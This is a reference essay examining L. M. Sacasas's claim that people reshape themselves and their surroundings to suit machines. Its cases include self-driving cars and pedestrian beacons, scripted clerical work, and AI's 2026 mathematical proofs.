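# L. M. Sacasas on How People Adapt Themselves to Machines

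## Sacasas and the thinkers he draws on

L. M. Sacasas writes The Convivial Society, a newsletter about technology and culture. He argues repeatedly that people often reshape themselves and their surroundings to suit machines, and that this helps explain why automation succeeds where it does. For example, driving is easier to automate on a road where every cyclist wears a beacon, and software can more easily replace a clerk who already works from a script. Sacasas builds the argument on older critics of industrial society, above all Ivan Illich and Jacques Ellul, and has since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI).

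Sacasas came to the subject from theology. He told Zachary Davis, the editor of the magazine Wayfare, that as a graduate student he read the sociologist Craig Gay on why many Christians live as if they were practical atheists. Gay argued that economic, political and technological structures shape people's daily habits, whatever they profess. Gay's book led Sacasas to Ellul, Hannah Arendt and Lewis Mumford. He kept a blog called The Frailest Thing, wrote for the journal The New Atlantis, and eventually turned the blog into the newsletter. His day job is running the Christian Study Center in Gainesville, Florida. This background is useful for reading him, because he tends to ask what habits a tool forms in its user before he asks how well the tool works.

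Sacasas is an essayist who often hedges. He told Sam, the interviewer in *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, that he prefers to raise questions and accepts that he doesn't supply the answers. He also called himself a temperate person who is drawn to radical writers. His strongest claims therefore often appear as quotations from other people, and readers need some care to tell how far he endorses them. In his 2021 essay *The Human-Built World Is Not Built For Humans*, published in The Convivial Society, he recommends Illich and Ellul because their critiques are thorough enough to be uncomfortable, though he allows that readers may reject their conclusions.

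### Convivial tools and technique

Sacasas named his newsletter, *The Convivial Society*, in homage to two books, Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* and, less obviously, Ellul's *The Technological Society*. He means the convivial society as the opposite of the technological one.

Illich was a priest, historian and social critic. In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) used "convivial" as a technical term for "a modern society of responsibly limited tools". He defined "tool" broadly, to include factories, school curricula and marriage laws as well as drills and brooms. He later narrowed the word to things a person can pick up and put down, as distinct from systems that a person lives inside. A tool is convivial to the extent that anybody can use it easily, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose of their own. Nobody needs a certificate to use it, and its existence does not oblige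 anyone to do so. The tool can be simple or advanced. Illich thought the telephone was convivial because callers could say what they wanted to whomever they chose. He did not want to abolish every tool that failed the test, but he wanted a balance in which those tools did not crowd out convivial ones.

Sacasas's everyday example is finding the way around a city. Using a map and compass takes effort and builds a skill. Satellite navigation is easier, but a driver who relies on it for years may find it hard to cross town without it. Sacasas uses Illich selectively here. Satellite navigation meets most of Illich's criteria, since almost anyone can use it, whenever they like, to reach a destination they picked themselves. Sacasas emphasizes a broader standard in the same book, that tools should widen a person's own competence and initiative, and satellite navigation falls short of it.

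Ellul, a French sociologist, defined *technique* as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity (1964 English edition, quoted by EBSCO). A marketing plan or a school timetable can be technique as much as an assembly line. In plainer words, technique is the drive to make every area of life as efficient as possible, until people stop asking why they should do something and ask only whether they can do it faster.

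An essay in The New Atlantis takes an example from the food journalist Michael Pollan. In the spring of 2020, American shoppers found empty shelves while some farmers dumped milk and killed livestock. The country had two separate food chains, each supplying about half the market, one for shops and the other for restaurants, schools and offices. Each chain fitted its own buyers so closely that, when the restaurants closed, farmers could not simply send the surplus to the shops. Both chains were efficient, but they did a poor job of feeding people in the crisis.

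*Postscript* (2022), a retrospective on Illich's book, documents the influence Illich and Ellul had on each other. Illich travelled to Bordeaux in November 1993 to pay homage to Ellul, and Ellul credited Illich with seeing the connections between technologies "perfectly". They disagreed on a question that matters for Sacasas, whether people can be reshaped to suit machines. Illich thought the reshaping eventually breaks down. He judged that a century-long experiment had failed and that "people cannot be schooled for a life at the service of machines". Ellul, in a passage that Sacasas quotes, thought the schooling had largely worked. People learn to cross the street at traffic lights, train for technical jobs and fill their leisure with technical products. By the time anyone asks them to take charge of technique, they have already adapted to it, and they have lost the independence and the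 standpoint they would need to object. Sacasas draws on both men and does not choose between them.

### The Myth of the Machine

Sacasas gave his argument its widest historical setting in *The Myth of the Machine*, a 2022 essay in The Convivial Society. He uses "myth" to mean a template that shapes what people want and build, rather than a falsehood. Here the template is a machine that runs by itself and is neutral on questions of value. Mumford had used the same title for a late work, but Sacasas notes that he uses the phrase independently of Mumford's argument.

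Sacasas starts from the modern presumption that knowledge could be objective, institutions impartial and technology neutral. In the seventeenth century, philosophers and scientists pursued objective knowledge by looking for what Arendt called an Archimedean point, a position outside any particular human situation from which to understand the world. In the eighteenth century, political liberals sought institutions that could settle disputes without adopting a creed or an account of the good life. Sacasas likens the result to a machine for adjudicating conflict. In the nineteenth century, people came to see technology as a neutral tool that would ordinarily serve the common good. Sacasas quotes the historian Leo Marx, who argued that Americans then slid into treating better technology as progress itself.

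In his account, these ideals share a comparison between the machine and the person. The machine looks dispassionate, consistent and efficient, while people have passions and biases and make mistakes. Anyone who accepts that contrast will conclude that a scientist, judge or official becomes more reliable by becoming more like a machine. Sacasas sees the same model in deism, the "invisible hand" of economics, and bureaucracies, which he describes as rule-based machines for outsourcing judgement.

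The order of events is something of a problem for this argument. By Sacasas's own dating, hopes for knowledge and politics became openly entangled with technology only in the nineteenth century, well after people had begun to pursue objectivity and impartiality. He answers that the entanglement was implicit in the machine metaphor from the start, and he points to La Mettrie's *Man the Machine* of 1747. That shows the comparison was available, but not that people valued impartiality because machines had impressed them. They may have wanted fair institutions for other reasons and found the machine a convenient image for them. Sacasas supplies one such reason himself when, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, he writes that the modern ideals arose partly from a desperate wish to end the violence that followed the Reformation. That motive doesn't involve machines, and it also means that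 the ideals did some good. Sacasas calls this the dark side of his thesis, since it leaves open what will contain such conflicts once people stop believing in impartial arbiters.

He thinks this belief has been failing for some time. From the late nineteenth century, scholars in many fields stressed how limited and situated human knowledge is. Citizens grew tired of bureaucracies and noticed how often supposedly impartial institutions took sides. Faith in neutral technology lasted longest, until disillusionment with social media and smartphones wore it down too. Sacasas reads much of the talk around AI as an attempt to rescue the old ideals. The reasoning is that machines should judge for people, who did not manage to judge like machines. Enormous quantities of data are supposed to supply the view from nowhere that people could not reach through detachment.

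Sacasas concludes that if the trouble with people is that they fail to match the machine, then the logic of the myth is to "bend the human to the shape of the machine" or to remove the human altogether, which in context means taking people out of the task or the decision. He adds that this never quite works and leaves people diminished, which puts him somewhere between Illich and Ellul.

Sacasas illustrates the point with a slogan from the Chicago world's fair of 1933 and 1934: "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms." According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Century of Progress Exposition*, this unofficial motto came from the fair's Hall of Science, which the organisers had promised to scientists in return for help with the fair's philosophy. Some of those scientists hoped to rebuild public trust after the chemical weapons of the First World War. *World's Fairs 1933-1939* traces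 the slogan to the official guidebook, while the Chicago Public Library's *Century of Progress Records* gives a milder ending, "Man Adapts". Either wording shows what promoters were happy to print, but tells us little about how people behaved. Ganz, in *The 1933 Chicago World's Fair*, describes people who did not conform, including the fan dancer Sally Rand, African Americans and groups of working women. They influenced the fair despite the obstacles they met.

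Sacasas would probably grant much of this. He warns that the essay generalises very broadly and that its claims may not hold up. He acknowledges that nobody ever achieved the objectivity, impartiality or neutrality he describes, and that the machine always had critics and rival metaphors. He suspects that his historical sequence may only reflect the limits of his own knowledge, and he tells readers outside the United States that parts of the analysis may not apply to them. With those concessions, the essay is an interpretation of a culture. It suggests where to look for people adapting themselves to machines, but the evidence that they do so has to come from particular cases.

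### What "legible" means

Several of those cases depend on the idea of being "legible" to a machine, which means being in a form the machine can detect, classify and act on. A barcode, for example, makes a tin of soup legible to a supermarket till. Sacasas used the word in his 2021 essay, when a US infrastructure bill included money for research on beacons that would make cyclists and pedestrians "legible to autonomous vehicles".

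The political scientist James C. Scott had already given "legibility" a much wider meaning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Rinehart (2024) explains in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* that Scott reached the idea after years of studying how people in Southeast Asia resisted authority. For Scott, a state simplifies a society to administer it. Officials cannot easily tax or conscript people they cannot identify, so they impose surnames, standard measures and land registers that a stranger can read. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), he gives the example of a road in Connecticut between Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several nearby towns have a Durham Road of their own. These names work well for the locals, but the state has to tell every road from every other,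 so it calls this one Route 77.

Making a society legible can also change it. France once taxed houses by counting their doors and windows, so peasants built houses with as few openings as possible, which Scott says harmed rural health for more than a century. German foresters, having worked out how to measure timber, replanted the forest as a single species, all of one age and in straight rows, so that it was easy to measure. The new forest gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century, and then growth declined steeply as the soil became depleted.

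Sacasas's phrase is narrower. A vehicle's sensors take the place of the official, and the stated purpose is to prevent a collision, not to tax or govern. The beacon still resembles the replanted forest, because in both cases the observer sees poorly and what it observes changes to make up for it. However, Sacasas does not mention Scott in that essay, and the resemblance is not evidence that he borrowed the idea. Schneier on Security's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* explicitly extends Scott's idea from governments to software. One of its examples is a restaurant that names itself "Thai Food Near Me" to suit a map app's search function.

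Being legible can be useful. Scott himself imagines a driver bleeding at the roadside, who needs the ambulance dispatcher to know which Durham Road this is. In replies to his essay at Cato Unbound, Donald Boudreaux argued that widely legible information lets entrepreneurs work together over long distances, and Brad DeLong argued that a state cannot protect places it cannot see. An objection to the beacons therefore has to rest on who must change and for whose benefit, not merely on the fact that they make cyclists legible.

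### Three claims

Sacasas makes his argument across essays and interviews and never presents it as one formal theory. This reference divides it into the following claims.

1. Machines often require people to adapt to them, by changing themselves or their surroundings so that the machine can work.
2. Machines most easily replace people who already had to act mechanically, as Sacasas argues in *Render Unto the Machine* about work that institutions had reduced to a script.
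3. Using a machine, AI included, changes the user's skills, habits and way of seeing the world.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, cyclists could wear beacons for years without losing any skill, and a machine might replace people whose work was never mechanical.

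## Changing people and streets to suit self-driving cars

The claim that machines often require people to adapt to them gets its clearest statement in "The Human-Built World Is Not Built For Humans", the 2021 essay in The Convivial Society. The news about the beacons prompted the essay, which is short and moves by association. Laid out in steps, its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Planners want cyclists and pedestrians to wear beacons so that self-driving cars can detect them.
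2. This follows an older pattern. Illich wrote in *Deschooling Society* that modern man tries to build a wholly man-made world, and finds that he can do so only by "constantly remaking himself to fit it".
3. Once the surroundings have changed, people who fail to adapt get the blame for what happens to them.
4. Few people object, because their upbringing has already fitted them to the system, which is Ellul's point about traffic lights.
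5. The human-built world is therefore not built for humans. People bend themselves to an economic and technical order that "exists for its own sake and not for ours".

Sacasas bases the third step on a story Illich told. In a Mexican village where no more than a dozen cars passed each day, a man was playing dominoes on the newly surfaced road in front of his house when a car sped through and killed him. The tourist who told Illich about it was deeply upset but still said, "The man had it coming to him." Sacasas thinks the tourist assumed that people have a duty to adapt to whatever technology arrives. He imagines a self-driving car killing a cyclist and an onlooker saying the same of her because she wasn't wearing her beacon. He also began to find it slightly absurd that he anxiously drilled his children about traffic, since children could once walk about safely without such training.

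A person was driving the car in the story and could have slowed down. A car that reliably stopped for people in the road would have spared the man. The story supports the claim that machines change what people must do to stay alive, but cars did that long before software could drive them, so it isn't evidence about automated cars in particular.

The last step also claims more than the earlier steps support. The road did serve some people, including whoever was in the car. Sacasas says the man probably neither needed nor wanted it, which may well be true, but then the complaint is that some people got a faster road and someone else was worse off for it. That conclusion is narrower than the essay's title and easier to defend.

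### What became of the beacons

Sacasas took the news from a Forbes story by Reid (2021), *Biden's $1.2 Trillion Infrastructure Bill Hastens Beacons For Bicyclists And Pedestrians*. Reid called the idea "beaconization" and wrote that the bill gave it an official seal of approval. Sacasas described such stories as saying everyone would have to wear sensors to survive on future roads.

The provision that Congress enacted required much less and does not oblige anyone to wear or carry anything. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, quotes it in full in its report *Research on Connected Vehicle Technology* (2024). Section 24219 required the agency to expand its research on including cyclists and other "vulnerable road users" in connected-vehicle systems, in which cars, people and roadside equipment exchange radio messages. The agency also had to report its findings within two years, including whether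 the available radio spectrum was sufficient.

The findings were not encouraging for beacons. In radio tests, performance dropped when 250 devices operated within 300 metres of each other, and NHTSA concluded that the existing spectrum might be too small for dense city centres, which have the most pedestrians to protect. Interference from neighbouring radio bands cut the range in some tests to about 25 metres, too short to help a pedestrian even when the car was travelling below 25 miles an hour.

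Many of the people building these systems already assumed that a large share of pedestrians would have no suitable device, so they were exploring "cooperative perception", in which a sensor on a pole or a vehicle detects a pedestrian and broadcasts a message for them. This shifts most of the adaptation from the person to the street, but it needs even more spectrum because several sensors may send messages about the same pedestrian at once. Other projects tested thermal cameras, or signs that warn pedestrians about turning buses.

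The government is still funding work on connected vehicles. ITS Digest's *Pedestrian Safety in the Spotlight* reports $60 million in grants for sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah, with an emphasis on pedestrians and other vulnerable people at intersections. Sacasas was right that officials took the idea seriously, but the universal beacon is still being researched, and its radio problem is unsolved.

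### Why changing the surroundings works

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has explained, independently of Sacasas, why engineers so often change a machine's surroundings instead of making the machine cleverer. In industrial robotics, a robot's "envelope" is the space in which it can work successfully. Floridi calls reshaping an environment to fit what a machine can do "enveloping".

His standard example is the dishwasher. Washing dishes by hand takes dexterity and judgement, so a robot that did it at the sink as a person does would be very hard to build. Engineers instead made a waterproof box with racks to hold the plates and jets to spray them. Inside the box, a simple machine is good enough. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Floridi's work notes that the result is indistinguishable from that of hand washing, although the process is drastically different.

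Floridi distinguishes a task's difficulty, which is how much skill it takes, from its complexity, which is how many steps and how much memory a computer needs for it. Tying a shoelace is simple but difficult, while chess is complex even though moving the pieces takes no skill. Computers handle complexity well and difficulty badly, so a good envelope turns a difficult task into a merely complex one. For the same reason, Floridi expected a driverless shuttle at an airport to be far more plausible than a driverless school bus in his village, which would have to deal with snow and missing signals.

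This gives Sacasas a mechanism that his essay lacks. When a machine succeeds, some of the credit may belong to the people who rearranged the world around it. That doesn't mean the rearranging did any harm. Dishwasher owners learn to stack the racks, and they save time in return. *AI and the path to envelopment* even recommends envelopes as a safety measure, because people can confine an AI system to a small physical or virtual environment where it does its job and cannot hurt anyone, even if nobody can see how it reaches its decisions. A street is a harder case than a kitchen because the people inside the envelope did not buy the machine.

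### The pogo stick

In 2018 a journalist at The Verge asked Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and promoter of self-driving cars, whether the cars could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng thought many teams' cars could handle one at a crossing, but said bouncing down the middle of a highway would be really dangerous. He added that "we should partner with the government to ask people to be lawful and considerate". The journalist summed up his view as making roads safe for the cars instead of the other way around.

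The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, pretended that Ng could not have said this and attributed it to a "Professor Confused". The promise had been that self-driving cars would fit into existing roads and eliminate traffic deaths. Now, Brooks wrote, they would do so provided everybody on the street was trained first. He argued that if governments could change everyone's behaviour that easily, they could do it today and save the 35,000 people who died each year on American roads, without new cars. Brooks also pointed to driverless trains, which usually run behind glass walls and platform doors because operators do not trust bystanders to stay clear. He expected cities to fence self-driving cars into limited areas before accepting poor safety from them.

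Ng's quoted words are milder than the summary that provoked Brooks. A pogo stick on a highway is dangerous whoever is driving, and people are already expected to obey the law. Brooks's reply is still valid against the summary, and against any company that advertises a car for existing streets and then asks pedestrians to behave differently. In the comments under the post, Brooks wrote that cities would have to change and people would have to adapt, over decades. He objected to a sales pitch that had left this out.

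### Playing chicken with a careful car

Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, reached nearly the opposite prediction, that self-driving cars would free pedestrians from some of the adapting they already do. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, models a street crossing as the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Here the players are a pedestrian, who can cross or wait, and a car, which can yield or keep going. In words, the payoffs look like this:

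| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | Pedestrian saves time, car loses time | Collision, far worse for the pedestrian |
| **Pedestrian waits** | Both lose time | Car saves time, pedestrian loses time |

The pedestrian and the driver each do best by going first while the other yields. But the pedestrian has much more to lose from a collision and can't rule out that the driver is drunk or looking at a phone, so on most streets pedestrians yield even when they have the right of way. Local custom matters too. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes Romans, who know when drivers will stop, strolling through traffic that terrifies tourists.

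Self-driving cars could change when it makes sense for a pedestrian to cross, as a simple calculation shows (the notation is illustrative, not Millard-Ball's). Let *b* be the value of the time saved by crossing now, *L* the harm of being hit, and *p* the chance that the car fails to stop. Crossing is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*b* > *pL*. Someone who considers being hit a million times worse than waiting should step out only if *p* is below about one in a million. No human driver can offer a pedestrian that assurance. A self-driving car that constantly monitors the road and is programmed to always obey the law might come close if it has room to brake, in which case the pedestrian would cross and the car would stop.

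The best way to win at chicken is to convince the other side that you will never swerve, and a cautious car cannot do that. Millard-Ball imagines that, as a result, Manhattan is gridlocked in 2050, pedestrians cross wherever they like, and children play basketball on residential streets.

But this is a thought experiment that depends on self-driving cars becoming common. In The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016), Millard-Ball says that asserting the right of way becomes worthwhile once enough self-driving cars are on the street. According to Scientific American, he also considers two other outcomes. People might keep driving themselves, because pedestrians still yield to human drivers. Or cities might restrain pedestrians with fences, fines and new liability rules, so that a pedestrian who broke the law would bear most of the blame for an accident. That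 last outcome resembles the verdict on the cyclist that Sacasas imagined, except that a court would assign the blame instead of an onlooker.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

Driverless taxis now provide some evidence. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was operating in 14 US cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). California had 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier, according to a count based on state regulator figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

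In the same filings, Waymo reported 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles in California from July to September, or 6.0 per million miles. That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published such data. The previous quarter had 291 collisions in fewer miles. The count includes any contact, however minor, so it can't be compared directly with police records of human drivers' crashes. But it does show that Waymo's collision rate fell over the year as the service grew.

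The cars detect pedestrians with their own sensors, and pedestrians have not had to carry a beacon or take a course. Only passengers need an app. The evidence so far is against the specific fear in Sacasas's essay.

The cars still depend on a good deal of human arrangement, most of which Waymo does itself. It has long mapped its streets in detail in advance, and it carries passengers only within set areas. Those areas are growing quickly. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company added this territory within a single week in October. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and returned to them at the end of July. When a car stops because it needs help, remote staff step in. Hubbard counted 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter, roughly one for every 200 miles. This is a kind of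 enveloping, but Waymo mostly picks streets its cars can handle rather than changing the streets. Brooks's guess about fenced-in service areas has held up well.

Sacasas could reply, though he does not in the essay, that Waymo did not have to train pedestrians because a century of ordinary cars had already done so. Its taxis arrived on streets that already had lanes, kerbs and signals, among people who had learned as children to stay out of the way. On Ellul's view, that earlier training is why self-driving cars seem to require so little new adaptation. The argument is plausible, but it attributes the adaptation to human-driven cars and makes the claim about automation harder to test.

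### Policing the people who get in the way

Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece in a transport newsletter, says that some pedestrians in Phoenix have begun to stop giving way to cars, as they discover that a robotaxi will not assert its right of way. It describes an imagined scene of a man strolling in front of a Waymo, but gives no figures on how often this happens. The author fears that if the habit spreads, buses and ambulances will get stuck behind robotaxis waiting for pedestrians.

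The newsletter considers having the taxis record offenders with their cameras, so that software could identify them by number plate or face and issue a fine. The author sees merit in this but thinks no Western city would dare. The law has been moving the other way. According to the newsletter, Virginia, Denver, California and New York City all decriminalised jaywalking between 2020 and 2024. Another remedy is to give robotaxis their own lanes, with barriers and designated crossings, in exchange for slower streets elsewhere. The author most favours shaming people who obstruct a taxi, either with a loud alarm or by having a remote operator tell them over a loudspeaker to step away. The piece concludes that the next step "is to program ourselves", now that we have programmed the machines to behave safely.

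The line strongly supports Sacasas's case. It is one newsletter's proposal, though, and its author has a point that the delay falls on other people, such as a nurse on the way to a shift. A cruder idea is to have the car itself frighten pedestrians. In an editorial on Millard-Ball's work, Paul Hansen mentions a developer's suggestion that cars could lurch "safely" at offending pedestrians. He replies that people would soon learn the threat was empty.

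### Which changes last, and who benefits

Some of these adaptations may be temporary. Waymo keeps extending the boundaries of its service area. Cars might also come to need less remote help, although in California the rate per mile stayed flat between the second and third quarters of 2026. Beacons could be temporary too, if cars' own sensors improve enough to make them unnecessary. But a temporary aid becomes hard to remove once other people rely on it. If carmakers came to assume that every cyclist had a beacon and tested their cars accordingly, a cyclist without one would be in more danger than before beacons existed. Fences and separate lanes last even longer, because a city has to pay to remove them.

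A lasting change isn't necessarily harmful. The glass doors on a driverless train platform are permanent, but they keep passengers off the track with almost no inconvenience. In a project in Georgia that NHTSA describes, people who use wheelchairs can enter their needs in a trip-planning app, and the traffic signals then give them longer to cross. They have to describe themselves in terms the system can use, but the crossing also adapts to them. A fence that sends pedestrians on a long detour so that robotaxis can keep their speed is worse, because the pedestrians walk farther while only the passengers get home sooner.

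## Machines and the work people already did mechanically

People on the road change so that a machine can work among them, but Sacasas thinks that workers often change years before the machine arrives, because their institution has already made them act like machines. He argues this in *Render Unto the Machine*, an essay published in The Convivial Society when Microsoft and Google were adding generative AI to their office software.

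Sacasas noticed that ordinary people were mostly using AI for thoughtless writing, box-ticking and bureaucratic requirements. He quotes Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, on performance reviews, which are boring to write but mean something when a manager writes them. With AI, the manager can skip the work and the review looks better. Mollick expected that AI would soon be writing both workplace documents and the replies to them.

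Sacasas argues that an organisation that wants speed, scale and profit gives its employees a script and little room for initiative or judgement, so a machine can replace them fairly easily. He adds that people who have handed over many basic competencies find it easier to imagine that a machine could replace them, and may even want it to. Once a job has lost all thought and responsibility, he writes, "of course we will welcome and celebrate its automation".

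These steps need different kinds of evidence. Whether software can do a job depends on the job and the software, but people's beliefs about whether they are replaceable can be wrong in either direction. Sacasas's thesis is mainly about those beliefs, since he wants to know how it became plausible that machines could displace people. He adds in a footnote that "AI" covers a wide assortment of technologies, not all of which fit his description. He therefore claims less about what AI can do than the essay's opening pages suggest.

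### A call to a credit card company

His main example is a couple of hours he spent on the phone with a credit card company. An automated service passed him to one department, which passed him to another and back again. He realised that he was meeting three kinds of agent:

- a machine
- a person whose actions conformed to the machine
- a person who somehow resisted conforming, and took some care and responsibility for his problem

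The last of these changed the whole experience, and the feeling of being stuck in a loop faded. Sacasas stresses that the employees who followed scripts were persons with full moral standing. He blames the system that set their standards and metrics, and he later added that he had a duty of his own, perhaps a greater one, to treat them as persons.

The distinction is useful because it separates what a worker is from how the job makes the worker behave, but the evidence for it is a single phone call. The helpful employee may have had more authority than the others, or a longer time limit, and a company could give every employee the same without anyone having to resist. It is also unclear why the company was still paying the scripted employees if they were already acting like machines and it already had an automated service.

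### Disabling professions

The argument about lost competence comes from Illich, who wrote of "disabling professions". He meant institutions that most people consider good, such as schools, medicine and transport. In Sacasas's summary, these institutions chiefly teach people that they are inadequate and need services that only the institutions can supply. A parent who hears often enough that teaching is for certified teachers may stop trying to teach a child to read. One reader of the essay recommended John McKnight's *The Careless Society* for its documented cases of citizens who used to help each other but became clients waiting for a professional.

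Dependence does not always mean that somebody has lost a skill, since hardly anyone could treat appendicitis at home before there were surgeons. Sacasas's use of the idea also has a gap, because the people a profession disables are usually its clients, while the people a machine replaces are usually workers. The fact that a customer can no longer do household accounts doesn't show whether software can replace the bank clerk. The connection may be that people who are used to standard service from a stranger will hardly mind getting it from a program, which is plausible, but the essay doesn't show it.

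### Routine tasks and tacit knowledge

Economists have a more precise account of why scripted work is easy to automate. In 2003 David Autor and two colleagues argued that a computer could take over only routine tasks, which they defined as those a programmer could spell out in explicit rules. But people cannot say exactly how they do many things, such as recognise a face or tell when a customer is about to lose patience. Autor calls this obstacle to automation Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell.

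This supports the first part of Sacasas's argument. A company that writes a script for its clerks has already done much of the programmer's work. But a task can be routine even if no institution made it so. Adding a column of figures has always followed rules, and the person doing it may be as thoughtful as anyone else the rest of the day.

Autor discusses two ways around the paradox. One is "environmental control", which Wladawsky-Berger (2014) describes as engineering the environment to make up for the limitations of machines. Floridi's enveloping does much the same. The other is machine learning, which Autor describes as building machines that infer from human examples the rules people apply but cannot state.

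A phone script is a sort of environmental control on the employee's half of the conversation. The customer's half was always harder to handle, because customers do not follow the script. They ramble, get angry and leave out the account number. Making sense of them took tacit skill, which is probably why the credit card company still needed people. Language models learned much of that skill from examples. So conformity to the machine helps explain which jobs were exposed to automation, but the timing depended on machines getting better, without clerks having to become any more mechanical.

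Machine learning also weakens the link between automation and routine. Autor wrote in 2014 that the challenges of replacing workers in tasks requiring adaptability, common sense and creativity "remain immense", a claim that has not held up well. His later work treats the effects of AI as much harder to predict. Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought* reports him asking whether earlier economic models can capture them at all. It also mentions some evidence that employers replace workers for the sake of automation, without any gain in productivity or quality. In those cases, a manager's enthusiasm for automation may matter more than how mechanical the job was.

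### Proofs that nobody had a script for

By late 2026 AI was doing extremely well at original mathematics, so its abilities were not limited to work that people had already made mechanical. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, picked out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009.

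Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns systems of equations of the form *xᵢ* − *xⱼ* = *bᵢⱼ*, in which the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Khot conjectured that if the clock is large enough, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 1% of the equations, even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. Roughly, that means no fast method exists unless there are also fast methods for a huge family of problems that most experts consider intractable. If the conjecture is true, even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard for many practical optimisation problems too.

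Earlier attempts at a proof relied on two known codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and got stuck. A code is a redundant way of writing down a solution, so that a few spot checks can show whether the solution is any good. The AI found a new, tree-based code that avoids the limitations of the other two. Moshkovitz's first reaction was that it was "some alien craziness". Aaronson (2026) reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that after studying it for several weeks with Khot and others, she was describing it as "Hadamard with a noise test". So the idea is recognisably related to earlier ones, but no expert had a procedure that would have produced it.

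There were other successes. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable proof. Earlier, in May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field.

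Physics is a weaker counterexample than it appears from the headline number. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without human hints, for under $3 each on average. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. In several cases the researchers first marked Astra wrong, then found the error in the expert's solution.

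But Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which generalise a known result with known techniques. Many contributors changed the parameters of a problem from one of their recent papers. One example moves a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. Supervisors often give this kind of exercise to new graduate students, so Sacasas could fairly say that academic physics also contains a good deal of mechanical work. Still, the students had no script to follow. They had to find the right paper, understand it and notice which formulas no longer applied. Two of the weaker AI systems failed at that last step.

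The mathematical results show that people's conformity to machines cannot explain what AI is able to do, although it may still explain why AI took over certain office tasks so quickly. Sacasas allows for this in his footnote, so the proofs count more against a broad reading of his essay than against the essay itself.

### Results that a program can check

An explanation that fits the mathematics better is that AI does best where a computer can check the result automatically. Sacasas does not make this claim, and it does not depend on people having behaved mechanically.

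If a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one, developers can let a model attempt a problem thousands of times and reinforce whatever worked. In mathematics, finding a proof may take great originality, but a proof checker called Lean can mechanically verify every step of a proof written in its language.

The AI's weaknesses are some evidence for this. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture passed Lean, which does not check the quality of the writing or the relevance of the citations. Moshkovitz found the accompanying paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and its citations were often irrelevant. Chandra and colleagues likewise found agents excellent at calculation but poor at choosing interesting problems or switching to more tractable ones. They stress that this is an impression they could not quantify.

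Their benchmark cannot settle the matter, because they chose only problems with checkable answers, and even converted formulas into numbers so that a program could grade them. A near-perfect score on such problems does not show that AI would do worse on others. And plenty of things that AI does well have no automatic check. Mollick's performance review is one of them. Managers could hand it over partly because nobody was checking it very closely. The two explanations overlap less than one might expect:

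| Work | Did people already follow a script? | Can a program check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfunctory performance review | Mostly | No |
| Scripted customer-service call | Yes, on the employee's side | Partly |
| Physics calculation in TheoPhysEval | No, but they used known techniques | Yes |
| Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | No | Yes |

Neither column accounts for every row, so it would be a mistake to look for a single property that makes work easy for AI.

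### Deciding in advance what counts as mechanical

The broad reading becomes circular if its defenders reply that mathematics must have been more mechanical than anyone thought. If a task counts as mechanical once a machine does it, no evidence could ever show a machine doing a task that isn't mechanical. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a similar habit among people who dismiss each new achievement of AI and promise to be impressed by the next one, though he is not writing about Sacasas.

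Sacasas partly avoids the problem because he describes mechanical work without mentioning machines, as work that has lost initiative, thought, judgement and responsibility. Anyone could look for those losses in an office that had never bought software. But he runs into the problem again when he writes that people discover a task suits automation because it was "already formulaic". If they discover this only after the task has been automated, they can easily see formulas everywhere.

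The economists handled this better because Autor and his colleagues measured routine work using job descriptions in a US government directory of occupations, rather than inferring it from what computers later did. Brett Frischmann, a law professor, and the philosopher Evan Selinger offer another possible measure. In the ordinary Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a human. Frischmann reverses this in *Human-focused Turing tests* by asking when people become hard to distinguish from machines. He proposes tests of arithmetic, generating random numbers, common sense and rationality. The philosopher John Danaher calls the boundary between human and machine the "Turing Line" in *Reverse Turing Tests*, a post for the technology-ethics institute IEET.

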